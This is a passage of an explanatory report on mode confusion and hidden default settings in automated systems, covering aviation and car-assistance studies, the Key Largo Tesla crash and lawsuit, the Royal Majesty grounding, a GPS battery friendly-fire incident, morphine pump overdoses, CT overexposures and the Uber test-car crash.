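All 19 pilots took the lesson, and no comparison group flew the four flights without it, so the experiment cannot fully separate the lesson's effect from that of an hour's practice on similar flights. The eye-tracking analysis compared successful and unsuccessful pilots on four of the 15 problems, two about altitude and speed restrictions and two about flaps. Successful pilots tended to look more at whichever display had the relevant information, and they looked at different displays when the problem changed. Zaal and colleagues therefore question how far instructors can teach a fixed pattern of looking.

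Airlines are interested in eye trackers that show instructors where a trainee is looking. An eye tracker would identify the seven pilots who apparently never looked at VNAV ALT. The nine who looked but did not act would seem to have checked the mode, unless the instructor also asked them what the aircraft would do next. Sarter finds that most guidance on monitoring describes the desired result without explaining how pilots should achieve it.

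### Spoken call-outs

Many airlines require pilots to say each mode change aloud. A pilot has to read the annunciation to do this properly, and saying it aloud gives the other pilot a chance to object. A call-out is also better evidence of awareness than a glance, because a distracted pilot can look at the annunciation but is unlikely to read it aloud.

The rule of calling out mode changes works less well when the automation makes the change itself, because a pilot has to notice the change before calling it out. When pilots command the change, they may call out the button they just pressed without checking that the mode engaged. A pilot can also say "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expect the aircraft to descend. Call-outs are meant to support attention, but pilots must already be paying attention to make them. Casner and Schooler, whose work Mumaw and Billman discuss, studied pilots who failed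 to make routine call-outs and found that their minds sometimes wandered. They also found that pilots could partly suppress this when they expected a short, important period of monitoring.

None of these experiments compared crews who called out modes with crews who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A useful comparison would count the mode problems each group corrected, because counting call-outs would measure only whether pilots follow the rule. The case for call-outs is strongest if both pilots tend to neglect the same instruments, as Jarvis's results suggest, because a pilot can hear a mode called out while looking at something else.

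## What drivers know about their car's active mode

Airline pilots lose track of modes even though they train on each type of aircraft, work in pairs and often call out mode changes. Drivers usually work alone, and can use a car's assistance systems without taking a lesson or reading the manual. The systems also resemble one another. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows behind a slower vehicle, lane centring steers, and automatic emergency braking brakes hard when a collision is close.

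Engineers classify these systems on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), summarised in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023). At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Level 2 is confusing because either speed or steering control can stop while the other continues.

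| Situation | Who steers | Who controls the speed | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control only | Driver | Car | Driver |
| Cruise control and lane centring | Car | Car | Driver |
| Lane centring stops in a sharp bend | Driver | Car | Driver |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Car, in some designs | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 automation | Car | Car | Car, until it asks the driver to take over |

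In a sharp bend, lane centring may switch itself off and then back on a few seconds later. The driver has to steer between these two uncommanded mode changes. A pilot who misses a mode change at cruising altitude often has minutes to discover it. A driver has much less time, because a car travelling at 62 miles per hour covers 91 feet every second.

### Typical confusions

Drivers may believe the automation is on when it is off. With many cruise controls, the main button only puts the system on standby, and the driver has to press another button to start it. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) describes a driver who presses "resume" when the system has no stored speed. Nothing happens, but the driver thinks the system is active and expects the car to slow down when another vehicle cuts in.

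Drivers may believe that the car will brake when it is only steering. Pressing the accelerator typically overrides cruise control until the driver releases the pedal. If lane centring continues, the steering wheel still moves by itself, so the car feels automated even though the driver is controlling the speed.

Some drivers know which mode is active but not which tasks it leaves to them. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) includes this uncertainty about roles in its definition of mode confusion. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may behave identically for an hour, but only the Level 2 driver has to watch for hazards such as a stopped truck.

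### Asking drivers to name the mode

Eom and Lee tested whether 40 drivers could name the mode of an adaptive cruise control in a simulator. The participants had little experience with cruise control, but had just heard a detailed explanation and practised. Each drove with three versions of the system and faced ten events per version, such as a red light or a car cutting in. After each event, the experimenter paused the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again.

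The conventional version had four modes: off, armed, cancelled and active. "Armed" meant that the system was on but had no stored speed, so the driver had to press "set". "Cancelled" meant that the system had stopped controlling the speed, usually because the driver had braked, but still had a stored speed, so "resume" would work. A second version added an "override" mode for when the driver pressed the accelerator. The conventional display showed this state as "active".

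For the third version, Eom and Lee changed the system's modes, keeping only off, cancelled and active. Switching the system on activated it immediately, and pressing the accelerator cancelled it, as braking did.

| Version | Wrong answers, display covered | Wrong answers, display visible | Drivers who said they had been confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five modes | 16.5% | 10% | 31 of 40 |
| Four modes | 16.5% | 8.3% | 19 of 40 |
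| Three modes | 4.5% | 1% | 2 of 40 |

Drivers' reports of confusion did not match their accuracy. With the display covered, they made 66 errors in 400 answers with each version, but 12 more drivers reported confusion with the five-mode version than with the four-mode version.

Seeing the display did not always help drivers identify the mode. In the five-mode version, they misnamed the armed mode 23 times out of 43 with the display covered and 18 times with it visible. Seeing it, fewer drivers mistook the mode for active (4 rather than 15), but more mistook it for cancelled (11 rather than 5). The armed and cancelled modes had similar colours, orange and red, and some drivers did not realise that they could tell the two apart by whether a set speed was present.

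The three-mode version also made the test easier, because drivers could not confuse armed with cancelled when the two were one mode. Counting armed, cancelled and override as a single answer in the five-mode version reduces its errors with the display covered from 66 to 31, an error rate of 7.8 percent. Most of the advantage of three modes therefore comes from distinctions that drivers no longer had to make. Those distinctions mattered in the five-mode version, because "resume" did nothing in the armed mode.

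The new machine would have prevented Degani's jolt on the exit ramp, because it does not resume by itself when the driver releases the accelerator. But if a driver speeds up briefly and forgets to press "resume", the car no longer slows down for traffic. Of the 18 errors with the display covered, 13 were this dangerous kind, in which the driver thought a cancelled system was active.

Researchers sometimes rely entirely on what drivers say. Avetisyan and colleagues had people in a simulated Level 3 car rate their own situation awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds, and got usable data from 44 of them. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal characteristics. Its predictions correlated well with the ratings (0.78), but a driver who is confidently wrong about the mode will give a high rating, and the model will learn to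 predict that high rating too. Avetisyan and colleagues list bias among the weaknesses of self-reports.

### Telling drivers about the system's limits

Drivers might cope better if the car warned them before a mode change. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65, who came to a simulator once a week for three weeks. The simulated car combined cruise control and lane centring. One group had a basic display of which systems were on. The other group also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, with text giving the reason. When a system stopped, this second group heard descending notes and felt jerks in the steering wheel.

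The 30-minute test drives at the start and end of the experiment each contained 20 events involving bends, fog, traffic jams or missing road markings. In four of these, part or all of the automation stopped. After each test drive, the drivers rated 12 statements about the system, and the researchers scored these ratings from 0 to 10 for accuracy.

| Measure | With warnings | Basic display |
|---|---|---|
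| Knowing that the system cannot handle every bend | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Knowing that cruise control cannot always brake enough for a slower vehicle | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of looking time on the instruments before the road markings disappeared | 13% | 5% |
| Distance from the lane centre after the automation stopped in fog | about 0.3 m | 0.43 m |

The warnings improved knowledge on only two of the 12 statements. If the statements were independent, two or more such differences would occur by chance about once in eight experiments, so this is fairly weak evidence. The low scores on braking are more worrying. Even with the warnings, drivers on average leaned towards the false belief that cruise control can match any slower vehicle, although a tutorial had explained this limit. They also could not reliably say whether cruise control kept working when lane centring stopped in a sharp bend, with average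 scores between 4.1 and 6.0, close to the middle of the scale.

Behaviour improved even less. The group with warnings kept closer to the lane centre in fog, according to the paper's table and conclusions, though one sentence in the results swaps the two groups' figures. The warnings made no significant difference to driving in bends, in traffic jams or on roads without markings. Practice helped more, and on roads without markings the average distance from the lane centre fell from 1.42 to 1.07 metres between the first and last test drives, with no significant difference between the groups.

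The drivers with warnings also raised their median rating of trust in the system by one point on a ten-point scale, while the other group's stayed the same. The added trust is a doubtful benefit, since these drivers were mostly no better at taking over.

### Automation that responds to distraction

A car can also change mode because of what the driver is doing. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 kilometres per hour while an eye tracker checked whether they were looking at the road. Six times per drive, they had to change a CD. In the "backup" condition, they steered by hand until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, when the car took over. In the "forced" condition, the car steered until they had looked away for that long, then handed the steering back. A third drive was entirely manual.

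| Condition | Median of each driver's largest distance from the lane centre | Drivers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2.49 m | 8 |
| Backup | 1.67 m | 22 |
| Forced | 3.14 m | 1 |

The forced condition resembles the way many Level 2 cars switch off when the driver is not paying attention. It was meant to bring drivers' eyes back to the road, but they looked away slightly more than in manual driving. They looked away even more in the backup condition.

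A bar on the dashboard was green while the car was steering and red while the driver was. In the forced condition, it turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the car handed steering back to the driver. By then the driver had already been looking away for 0.75 seconds and was unlikely to see the warning. The driver would have been more likely to notice a sound or a vibration.

The experiment measured behaviour and preferences, but drivers were not asked which mode was active. Some of the swerving in the forced condition may also have been caused by the simulator. Its physical steering wheel did not turn with the automation, so if the wheel was off centre at the handover, the car's steering jumped to match it. Like the other experiments, this one took place in a simulator, where a mistake has no consequences.

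### The Key Largo crash

A crash in Florida shows how the same gaps between knowledge, expectation and behaviour can occur on real roads. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a Level 2 system. It combines cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. The car went through a stop sign at a T-intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

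*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts that both sides agreed on before the trial. Cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee drove faster by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit until he released the pedal, but the car continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

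The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also switched off automatic emergency braking and Autopilot's control of speed and distance. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), Tesla contended that accelerating past the set speed disables emergency braking. Neither party disputed that the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound a warning.

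When a driver has overridden cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard displays a message that cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this message 66 seconds before the crash, when he was more than a mile from the intersection if he was already driving at 62 miles per hour. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, some 150 feet from the Tahoe, Autopilot switched off and displayed another visual alert. According to another part of the order, McGee received no alert after the first one, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Either way, a visual alert was of little use to McGee because he was looking for his phone on the floor.

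As the court describes it, the dashboard message was about cruise control, so a driver who read it could still have expected emergency braking, a separate system, to stop the car.

McGee's account shows why researchers need to separate what drivers know from what they expect. He testified that he understood the car was not self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job, but he also said he thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver can accept responsibility and still count on the car as a backup.

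His behaviour suggests that he counted on it. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot became unavailable because he had ignored its warnings to pay attention. He often responded by stopping, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had one strikeout earlier in the drive that ended in the crash.

This evidence makes mode confusion plausible but does not prove that it caused the crash. McGee described his beliefs after the crash, when he had reason to blame the car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and one of them had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

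### Benavides v. Tesla

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. According to Fortune (2025), they had also settled a separate suit against McGee. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two alleged design defects. First, drivers could allegedly switch Autopilot on outside the roads it was designed for. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a two-lane county road. Second, the car allegedly did too little to keep drivers attentive, and one of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. On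 the failure-to-warn claim, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports Judge Bloom's view that the warnings in the owner's manual appeared unambiguous. The plaintiffs argued, in part, that they were inadequate because they were inaccessible.

Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he had overridden cruise control by pressing the accelerator and that no technology on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that the car had detected the end of the road and should have responded regardless of how he was driving.

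In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. It assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective, that the company had provided extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the injuries. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

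Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

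### What UN rules require the car to show

The United Nations has separate vehicle regulations for Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Many countries apply them, but the United States sets its own rules. Neither regulation existed when McGee crashed.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. As first adopted, it requires a dedicated visual signal for as long as the system is active, and part of that signal must be noticeable in the driver's peripheral vision. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must change the signal and add a sound or vibration. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. When the system switches off, the car must make a sound, unless the request to take over already included one.

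These requirements deal well with the mistaken belief that automation is still on, because the driver can learn of the change without looking at the dashboard. They also help clarify who is responsible, since the request marks when the driver has to act.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which include Level 2 systems like Autopilot. The car must show whether the system is on standby or active, check that the driver is paying attention, and escalate its warnings if the driver isn't. Manufacturers also need a strategy for keeping drivers aware of the system's mode and stopping them from relying on it too much.

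A display of "standby" or "active" would have helped the drivers in Eom and Lee's experiment who mistook an armed system for an active one. It would not be enough to show a driver whose foot is on the accelerator whether the car will still brake. The display would also have to show separately whether the car is steering, keeping its distance and ready to brake in an emergency. Drivers would then have more states to tell apart, and those in the experiment made most of their mistakes when they had to distinguish several kinds of standby.

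## Default settings and automatic fallback

A value or method that the operator never chose, and so has no reason to remember, can become active in four common situations.

| Situation | What becomes active | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts for the first time | A value chosen by the manufacturer or deployer | A new camera dates its photographs to 1 January |
| Power returns after a cut or a battery change | A factory value, or one the system works out afresh | An oven clock restarts at midnight |
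| The operator leaves a field untouched | The value already in the field | A booking form reserves a table for two |
| A sensor fails | A simpler method, called a fallback | A phone without satellite reception estimates its position from nearby wireless networks |

Some AI services also fall back, by switching to another model.

When an autopilot changes mode, text on the display usually changes too. A default value, however, appears in the same place and format as a chosen one, so the display looks normal. A fallback can be even harder to notice because the number on the screen keeps updating even though it now comes from a different source.

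### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The main account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

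The autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and the receiver fell back to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, speed and heading. It did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles over 33 and a half hours, an average drift of only about half a knot. The NTSB writes that the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, but its own log times support that figure only when counting from departure.

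The cruise line had chosen to configure the receiver to fall back in this way, which required an optional interface box and the selection of a "HYBRID" mode, according to the NTSB (1995). The watch officers, however, had to notice when the fallback happened. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, said that nobody had told it about this fallback. It had expected Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, to take over if the GPS failed.

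Several pieces of equipment could have revealed the problem.

| Equipment | What it showed after the fallback |
|---|---|
| Central console | A map with the ship on its planned track, as before |
| GPS receiver, in the chart room behind the console | Small letters, "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) |
| Loran-C receiver, also in the chart room | The ship's correct position, at least when it ran aground |
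| Automatic log, on the rear wall of the bridge | Courses alternating between 197° and 000°, while the ship steered about 336° |
| Depth alarm | Nothing, because it was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres |

The receiver had also chirped for one second when it switched, but the officers probably could not hear the chirp from the console. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

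All the watch officers testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before. They still missed them on this voyage, although they plotted the ship's position every hour from coordinates on the same small screen. These plots copied the receiver's error onto a paper chart, so they did not provide an independent check on the automation.

An alarm in the autopilot failed for a similar reason. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if its result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This worked as long as the receiver used satellites. After the fallback, both devices calculated the position from the same compass and speed readings, so their results matched and the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted away from the calculated position.

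Brief GPS faults on earlier voyages had usually set this alarm off. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of reading the receiver's display, and so took its silence to mean that the GPS was working.

The convincing map also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw outside. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so he told the captain that he had seen it. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The NTSB blamed his inaction, the officers' overreliance on the automation, their training and the design of the equipment.

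### The receiver's battery change

On 5 December 2001, a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb hit an American command post north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. It killed three US soldiers and injured 20, according to *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002). Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) reports that five Afghans also died and that Hamid Karzai, soon to be the country's interim leader, was among the injured.

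StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the most detailed account. An Air Force controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate a Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy aircraft. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force used. The battery was low, so he replaced it, unaware that the receiver calculates its own position when switched on. He passed on the receiver's coordinates as the target's.

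Defaulting to the receiver's own position is sensible when a soldier is navigating but dangerous when the soldier is about to report a target. The two sets of coordinates are also hard to tell apart, since a target two kilometres to the north differs by less than 0.02 degrees of latitude. The change of format may have made the error harder to catch because the controller already expected the digits to look different.

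The evidence is weaker than for the Royal Majesty. Loeb's source was an unnamed senior defence official, and the press accounts may share a common origin and differ on how the coordinates reached the aircraft. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* reports that the receiver transmitted them to the bomber, while the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports that the controller sent them by radio. If he did, he handled the wrong numbers himself without recognising them as his own position.

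### The painkiller pump

A patient-controlled painkiller pump gives a dose of a drug such as morphine when the patient presses a button. The nurse programs the dose in milligrams and the drug's concentration, and the pump calculates how much liquid to deliver. If the nurse programs a concentration of 1 milligram per millilitre (mg/ml) but loads a 5 mg/ml cassette, the pump will deliver 2 ml for a 2 mg dose, and the patient will receive 10 mg of morphine.

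On one widely used model, the Abbott Lifecare 4100, the factory configuration offered four options in a fixed order, and the first two were morphine at 1 mg/ml and morphine at 5 mg/ml. A hospital's engineers could activate two other configurations. *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (Vicente, 2000) explains that in those configurations the screen started at 0.1 mg/ml, which a nurse could accept or change with arrow buttons. A nurse who accepted this value by mistake with a 5 mg/ml cassette would give the patient 50 times the intended dose.

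In 2003, Vicente and four colleagues described the death of a healthy 19-year-old woman after a Caesarean section. The hospital had run out of 1 mg/ml morphine cassettes, so a nurse loaded a 5 mg/ml cassette into the pump. When the patient died seven and a half hours later, 23 of the cassette's 30 ml were gone, which is 115 mg of morphine at the labelled strength. About an hour before her death, the pump's display had shown only 20 mg.

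The pump had a safety limit of 30 mg in four hours. But it calculated the limit from the programmed concentration, so at 1 mg/ml it would have allowed 30 ml, the whole cassette. A second nurse had checked the programmed dose and limit when the patient reached the ward, but not the concentration setting, and she had no key to open the pump and read the cassette's label.

Nobody preserved the pump's electronic record, so the programming error can only be inferred from the ratio between the amount of drug missing and the amount displayed. It is also not certain that the first nurse accepted the preset value, although the error fits the factory configuration, in which 1 mg/ml came first. The nurse had programmed such pumps at least 50 times a year, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

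Vicente and his colleagues also estimated how often programming errors on this model killed patients. They found between five and eight reported deaths over 12 years, a range because some deaths may have been counted twice. Earlier research had found that reporting systems pick up only 1.2 to 7.7 percent of harmful events. Dividing the lowest count by the highest reporting rate gives 65 deaths, and dividing the highest count by the lowest rate gives 667. Based on the manufacturer's figure of 22 million patients, the probability of death is between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000.

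The tenfold range comes mostly from the reporting rates, which may not apply to deaths. Hospitals probably report a death more often than a minor overdose, so the true figure could be below 65. The estimate also includes every fatal programming error, whether or not a nurse had accepted a default. Less serious errors are much more common. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 young surgical patients, in which 0.19 percent of cases involved a pump-related error, mostly misprogramming.

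### Forcing a choice

The obvious remedy is to make the nurse enter the concentration. A defender of the existing pump had argued that accepting the value on the screen was already an active decision. Vicente replied that pressing a button does not prove that a person has read or thought about anything. A nurse who accepts the same value every day may do so by habit. An "Are you sure?" screen has the same weakness, because people can learn to press that button by habit too.

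Starting the display at zero or at the highest concentration would avoid this particular overdose. In *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*, written at Abbott's request, Andre (2000) objected that nurses would still enter wrong numbers, such as 0.5 instead of 5.0. He thought such slips were also the more likely cause of the reported overdoses, and pointed to two cases in which the programmed concentration was ten times too low. But a nurse who accepts 0.1 mg/ml when the cassette contains 1 mg/ml also makes a tenfold error, so these cases fit either explanation.

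Andre's stronger argument is about nurses who already know the pump. Suppose the manufacturer swapped the first two options, putting 5 mg/ml before 1 mg/ml.

| Cassette | Habit from the old order | Result with the new order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg/ml | Accept the first option | One fifth of the intended dose |
| 5 mg/ml | Reject the first option, accept the second | Five times the intended dose |

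The change would create a new way to cause the overdose it was meant to prevent. Andre expected a "huge increase" in errors but reported no measurements of this design.

Vicente's team did test a different redesign, which reduced the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12. He describes it in *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety* (where his name is misprinted as Vincent). Nurses who averaged more than five years' experience with the old design made some dangerous concentration errors on a simulation of it, but none on the new design after half an hour of practice. They could evidently overcome their old habits. However, the redesign changed much more than the starting value, and a short experiment cannot show which habits nurses would form after years with it.

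A hospital can also remove the choice by stocking a single concentration. *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children* describes a hospital that replaced individually prepared syringes with prefilled ones. Reported incidents fell from 34 to 20, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). Reports of a wrong dose fell from eight to none, but staff now had to manage a stock of prefilled syringes, and reports of wrong, missing or passed expiry dates rose from two to five.

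### Marking a default or restoring the last setting

An oven clock flashes after a power cut to show that nobody has set the time. Similarly, a pump could label its concentration "preset" until a nurse changes or confirms it, and a targeting receiver could label its coordinates "own position". The receiver's label would give the operator the information that was missing in Afghanistan.

Operators may miss a small mark, as the Royal Majesty's officers missed "DR" for more than a day. They would also soon stop noticing a mark next to every untouched setting, since most settings on most devices stay at their defaults. And if a nurse confirms a wrong preset value by habit, the mark disappears and the value looks like a deliberate choice.

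Restoring the last setting would have helped the controller, because the receiver would have shown the target again after the battery change. But the last setting can be wrong for the present situation. Officers on the Royal Majesty set the depth alarm to 0 metres in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. They normally changed it to 3 metres at sea, but nobody did so on the voyage when the ship ran aground. The NTSB concluded that an alarm set to 3 metres might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding. A pump that restored its last concentration could likewise apply one patient's setting to the next patient's cassette. People may even find a restored value harder to question than a factory default, because somebody once chose it for a good reason.

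### Stopping or sounding an alarm

A system can also stop when it lacks a reliable value. The pump could deliver nothing until a nurse enters the concentration, and the receiver could show dashes until the controller selects a position. The delay may leave a patient in pain or an aircraft waiting for a target.

STN Atlas had designed the Royal Majesty's autopilot to recognise a GPS failure when the receiver sent empty data or stopped transmitting. The autopilot would then have switched to dead reckoning and highlighted the change on every navigation and radar display. But the receiver switched to its own dead reckoning and kept sending plausible positions. It labelled them invalid in the data, but the autopilot did not read that label. The receiver's fallback, which was less visible, therefore prevented the autopilot's from starting. After the accident, STN Atlas took steps to keep receivers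 with a dead-reckoning mode out of its systems.

The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and concluded that one would have alerted the officers to the antenna fault shortly after they left Bermuda. This conclusion concerns only one accident, but it is convincing because the existing chirp lasted a second and the ship then sailed for more than a day. But people can silence an alarm without dealing with its cause, and an alarm that usually works can lead them to stop checking anything else, as the officers apparently did when they relied on the autopilot's alarm.

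"Smart" pumps compare the programmed dose with stored limits and alert staff when it falls outside them. A 2006 study by Wetterneck, summarised in *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, found that about three alerts a day led staff to reprogram a dose. In Canada, a hospital system introduced smart pumps along with standard orders and compulsory error reporting. Errors with patient-controlled painkillers fell significantly, mainly because staff made fewer programming errors, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Impact of a comprehensive safety initiative on patient-controlled analgesia errors* (2011). Because the hospital system introduced the three measures together, their separate effects are unknown. Dose limits also cannot detect every wrong default. In the fatal case, the prescribed dose was normal and so was a concentration of 1 mg/ml, but the cassette did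 not contain that concentration. A pump or a nurse has to check the cassette itself to find that error.

On a ship, the equivalent is to compare two independent receivers, which the NTSB also recommended. The alarm's threshold matters because, near Bermuda, the officers expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both were working, so the existing alarm's 200-metre limit would have caused constant false alarms. An alarm set at two miles would have avoided most of these. At the average drift of half a knot, it would have sounded about four hours after the cable came loose, when the ship still had more than a day to correct its course.

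## When the people who run a system change the manufacturer's settings

Besides defaults, operators inherit settings chosen by someone at the deployer, such as an engineer, a supervisor or a purchasing department. The manufacturer tests the system in one configuration and writes the manual for it. The deployer then changes something, often for a good reason, but the screen doesn't show the change to people who come on shift afterwards. A nurse can read every number on a heart monitor correctly without learning that its alarm limits differ from those in the manual or on the ward where she worked last month. Her mental model was right for the monitor on that ward, and she sees no reason to revise it for this one.

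### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What the operator may wrongly expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning within the allowed range | A hospital alters the dose in a stored scan protocol | The usual dose |
| Switching off a safeguard | A fitter bridges the switch that stops a machine when its door opens | The machine will stop when the door opens |
| Leaving out an option | An airline buys an aircraft without an extra indicator | A warning that, unknown to the airline, needs the indicator |
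| Changing the software | An airline updates the navigation software on part of its fleet | Every aircraft will follow the same track |

These changes are hard to notice for different reasons. The system accepts any value within its allowed range, so it gives no warning when someone tunes a setting. A missing safeguard makes no difference until the emergency it was meant for. When a deployer leaves out an option, the system has worked that way since delivery, so nobody remembers a change. New software can alter behaviour that no setting describes, and the only visible sign may be a version number on a maintenance page, as with the Embraers that flew different tracks from Cairns.

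### The brain scans at Cedars-Sinai

A CT scanner uses X-rays to make images of the inside of the body. The technologist who runs it normally selects a stored protocol, a named set of values for one type of scan, instead of entering each value by hand. Anyone who edits a protocol can therefore change the dose for every later patient scanned with it.

In August 2009 a patient told Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles about patchy hair loss after a brain perfusion scan, which doctors use to diagnose strokes. The hospital stopped these scans and investigated. According to Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure*, the hospital found that 206 patients had received about eight times the expected dose over 18 months, an average of one every two or three days. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010)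 gives a peak skin dose of 0.5 gray for the hospital's unmodified protocol, so eight times the dose would be about 4 gray.

The hospital blamed a misunderstanding about an "embedded default setting". The FDA found that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications, and it found no evidence that the manufacturers had helped to alter any protocol. It also warned about automatic exposure control, a feature meant to reduce radiation dose. When a user switches it on, the scanner fills in related values by default, so one deliberate change can bring in several values that nobody has considered and that may not suit the scan. The FDA gave this as a general warning and did not say it was the cause at Cedars-Sinai.

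The error could persist because the altered protocol produced consistent doses. CT control screens show a dose index, and in October 2009, after the overdoses had come to light, the FDA urged hospitals to compare it with the dose normally associated with the protocol. But a technologist who compared it only with the previous week's scans would have seen nothing unusual, because those scans also used the altered protocol. The error probably wasn't visible in the images either, since a higher dose generally makes a CT image less grainy. To find it, someone had to compare the dose with a figure from before the change or from outside the hospital.

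By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 patients overexposed by scanners from two manufacturers at six hospitals. The true number may be higher. The FDA points out that a dose can be above the expected level but too low to cause hair loss or reddened skin, and then nobody has a reason to check for it. The FDA found no violations by the manufacturers, but it asked them to explain their default protocols better and worked with them on software checks for unreasonably high doses.

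### Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo had equipped it with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo's systems worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system drove it.

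Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for deciding between them if both sent braking commands. Uber's system could brake by itself, but it was less capable than Volvo's in some respects:

- After it detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it held back for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over.
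- It braked at no more than 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could manage an average of 0.92 g on that road.
- If braking at 0.71 g could not prevent a collision, it did not brake that hard merely to soften the impact.

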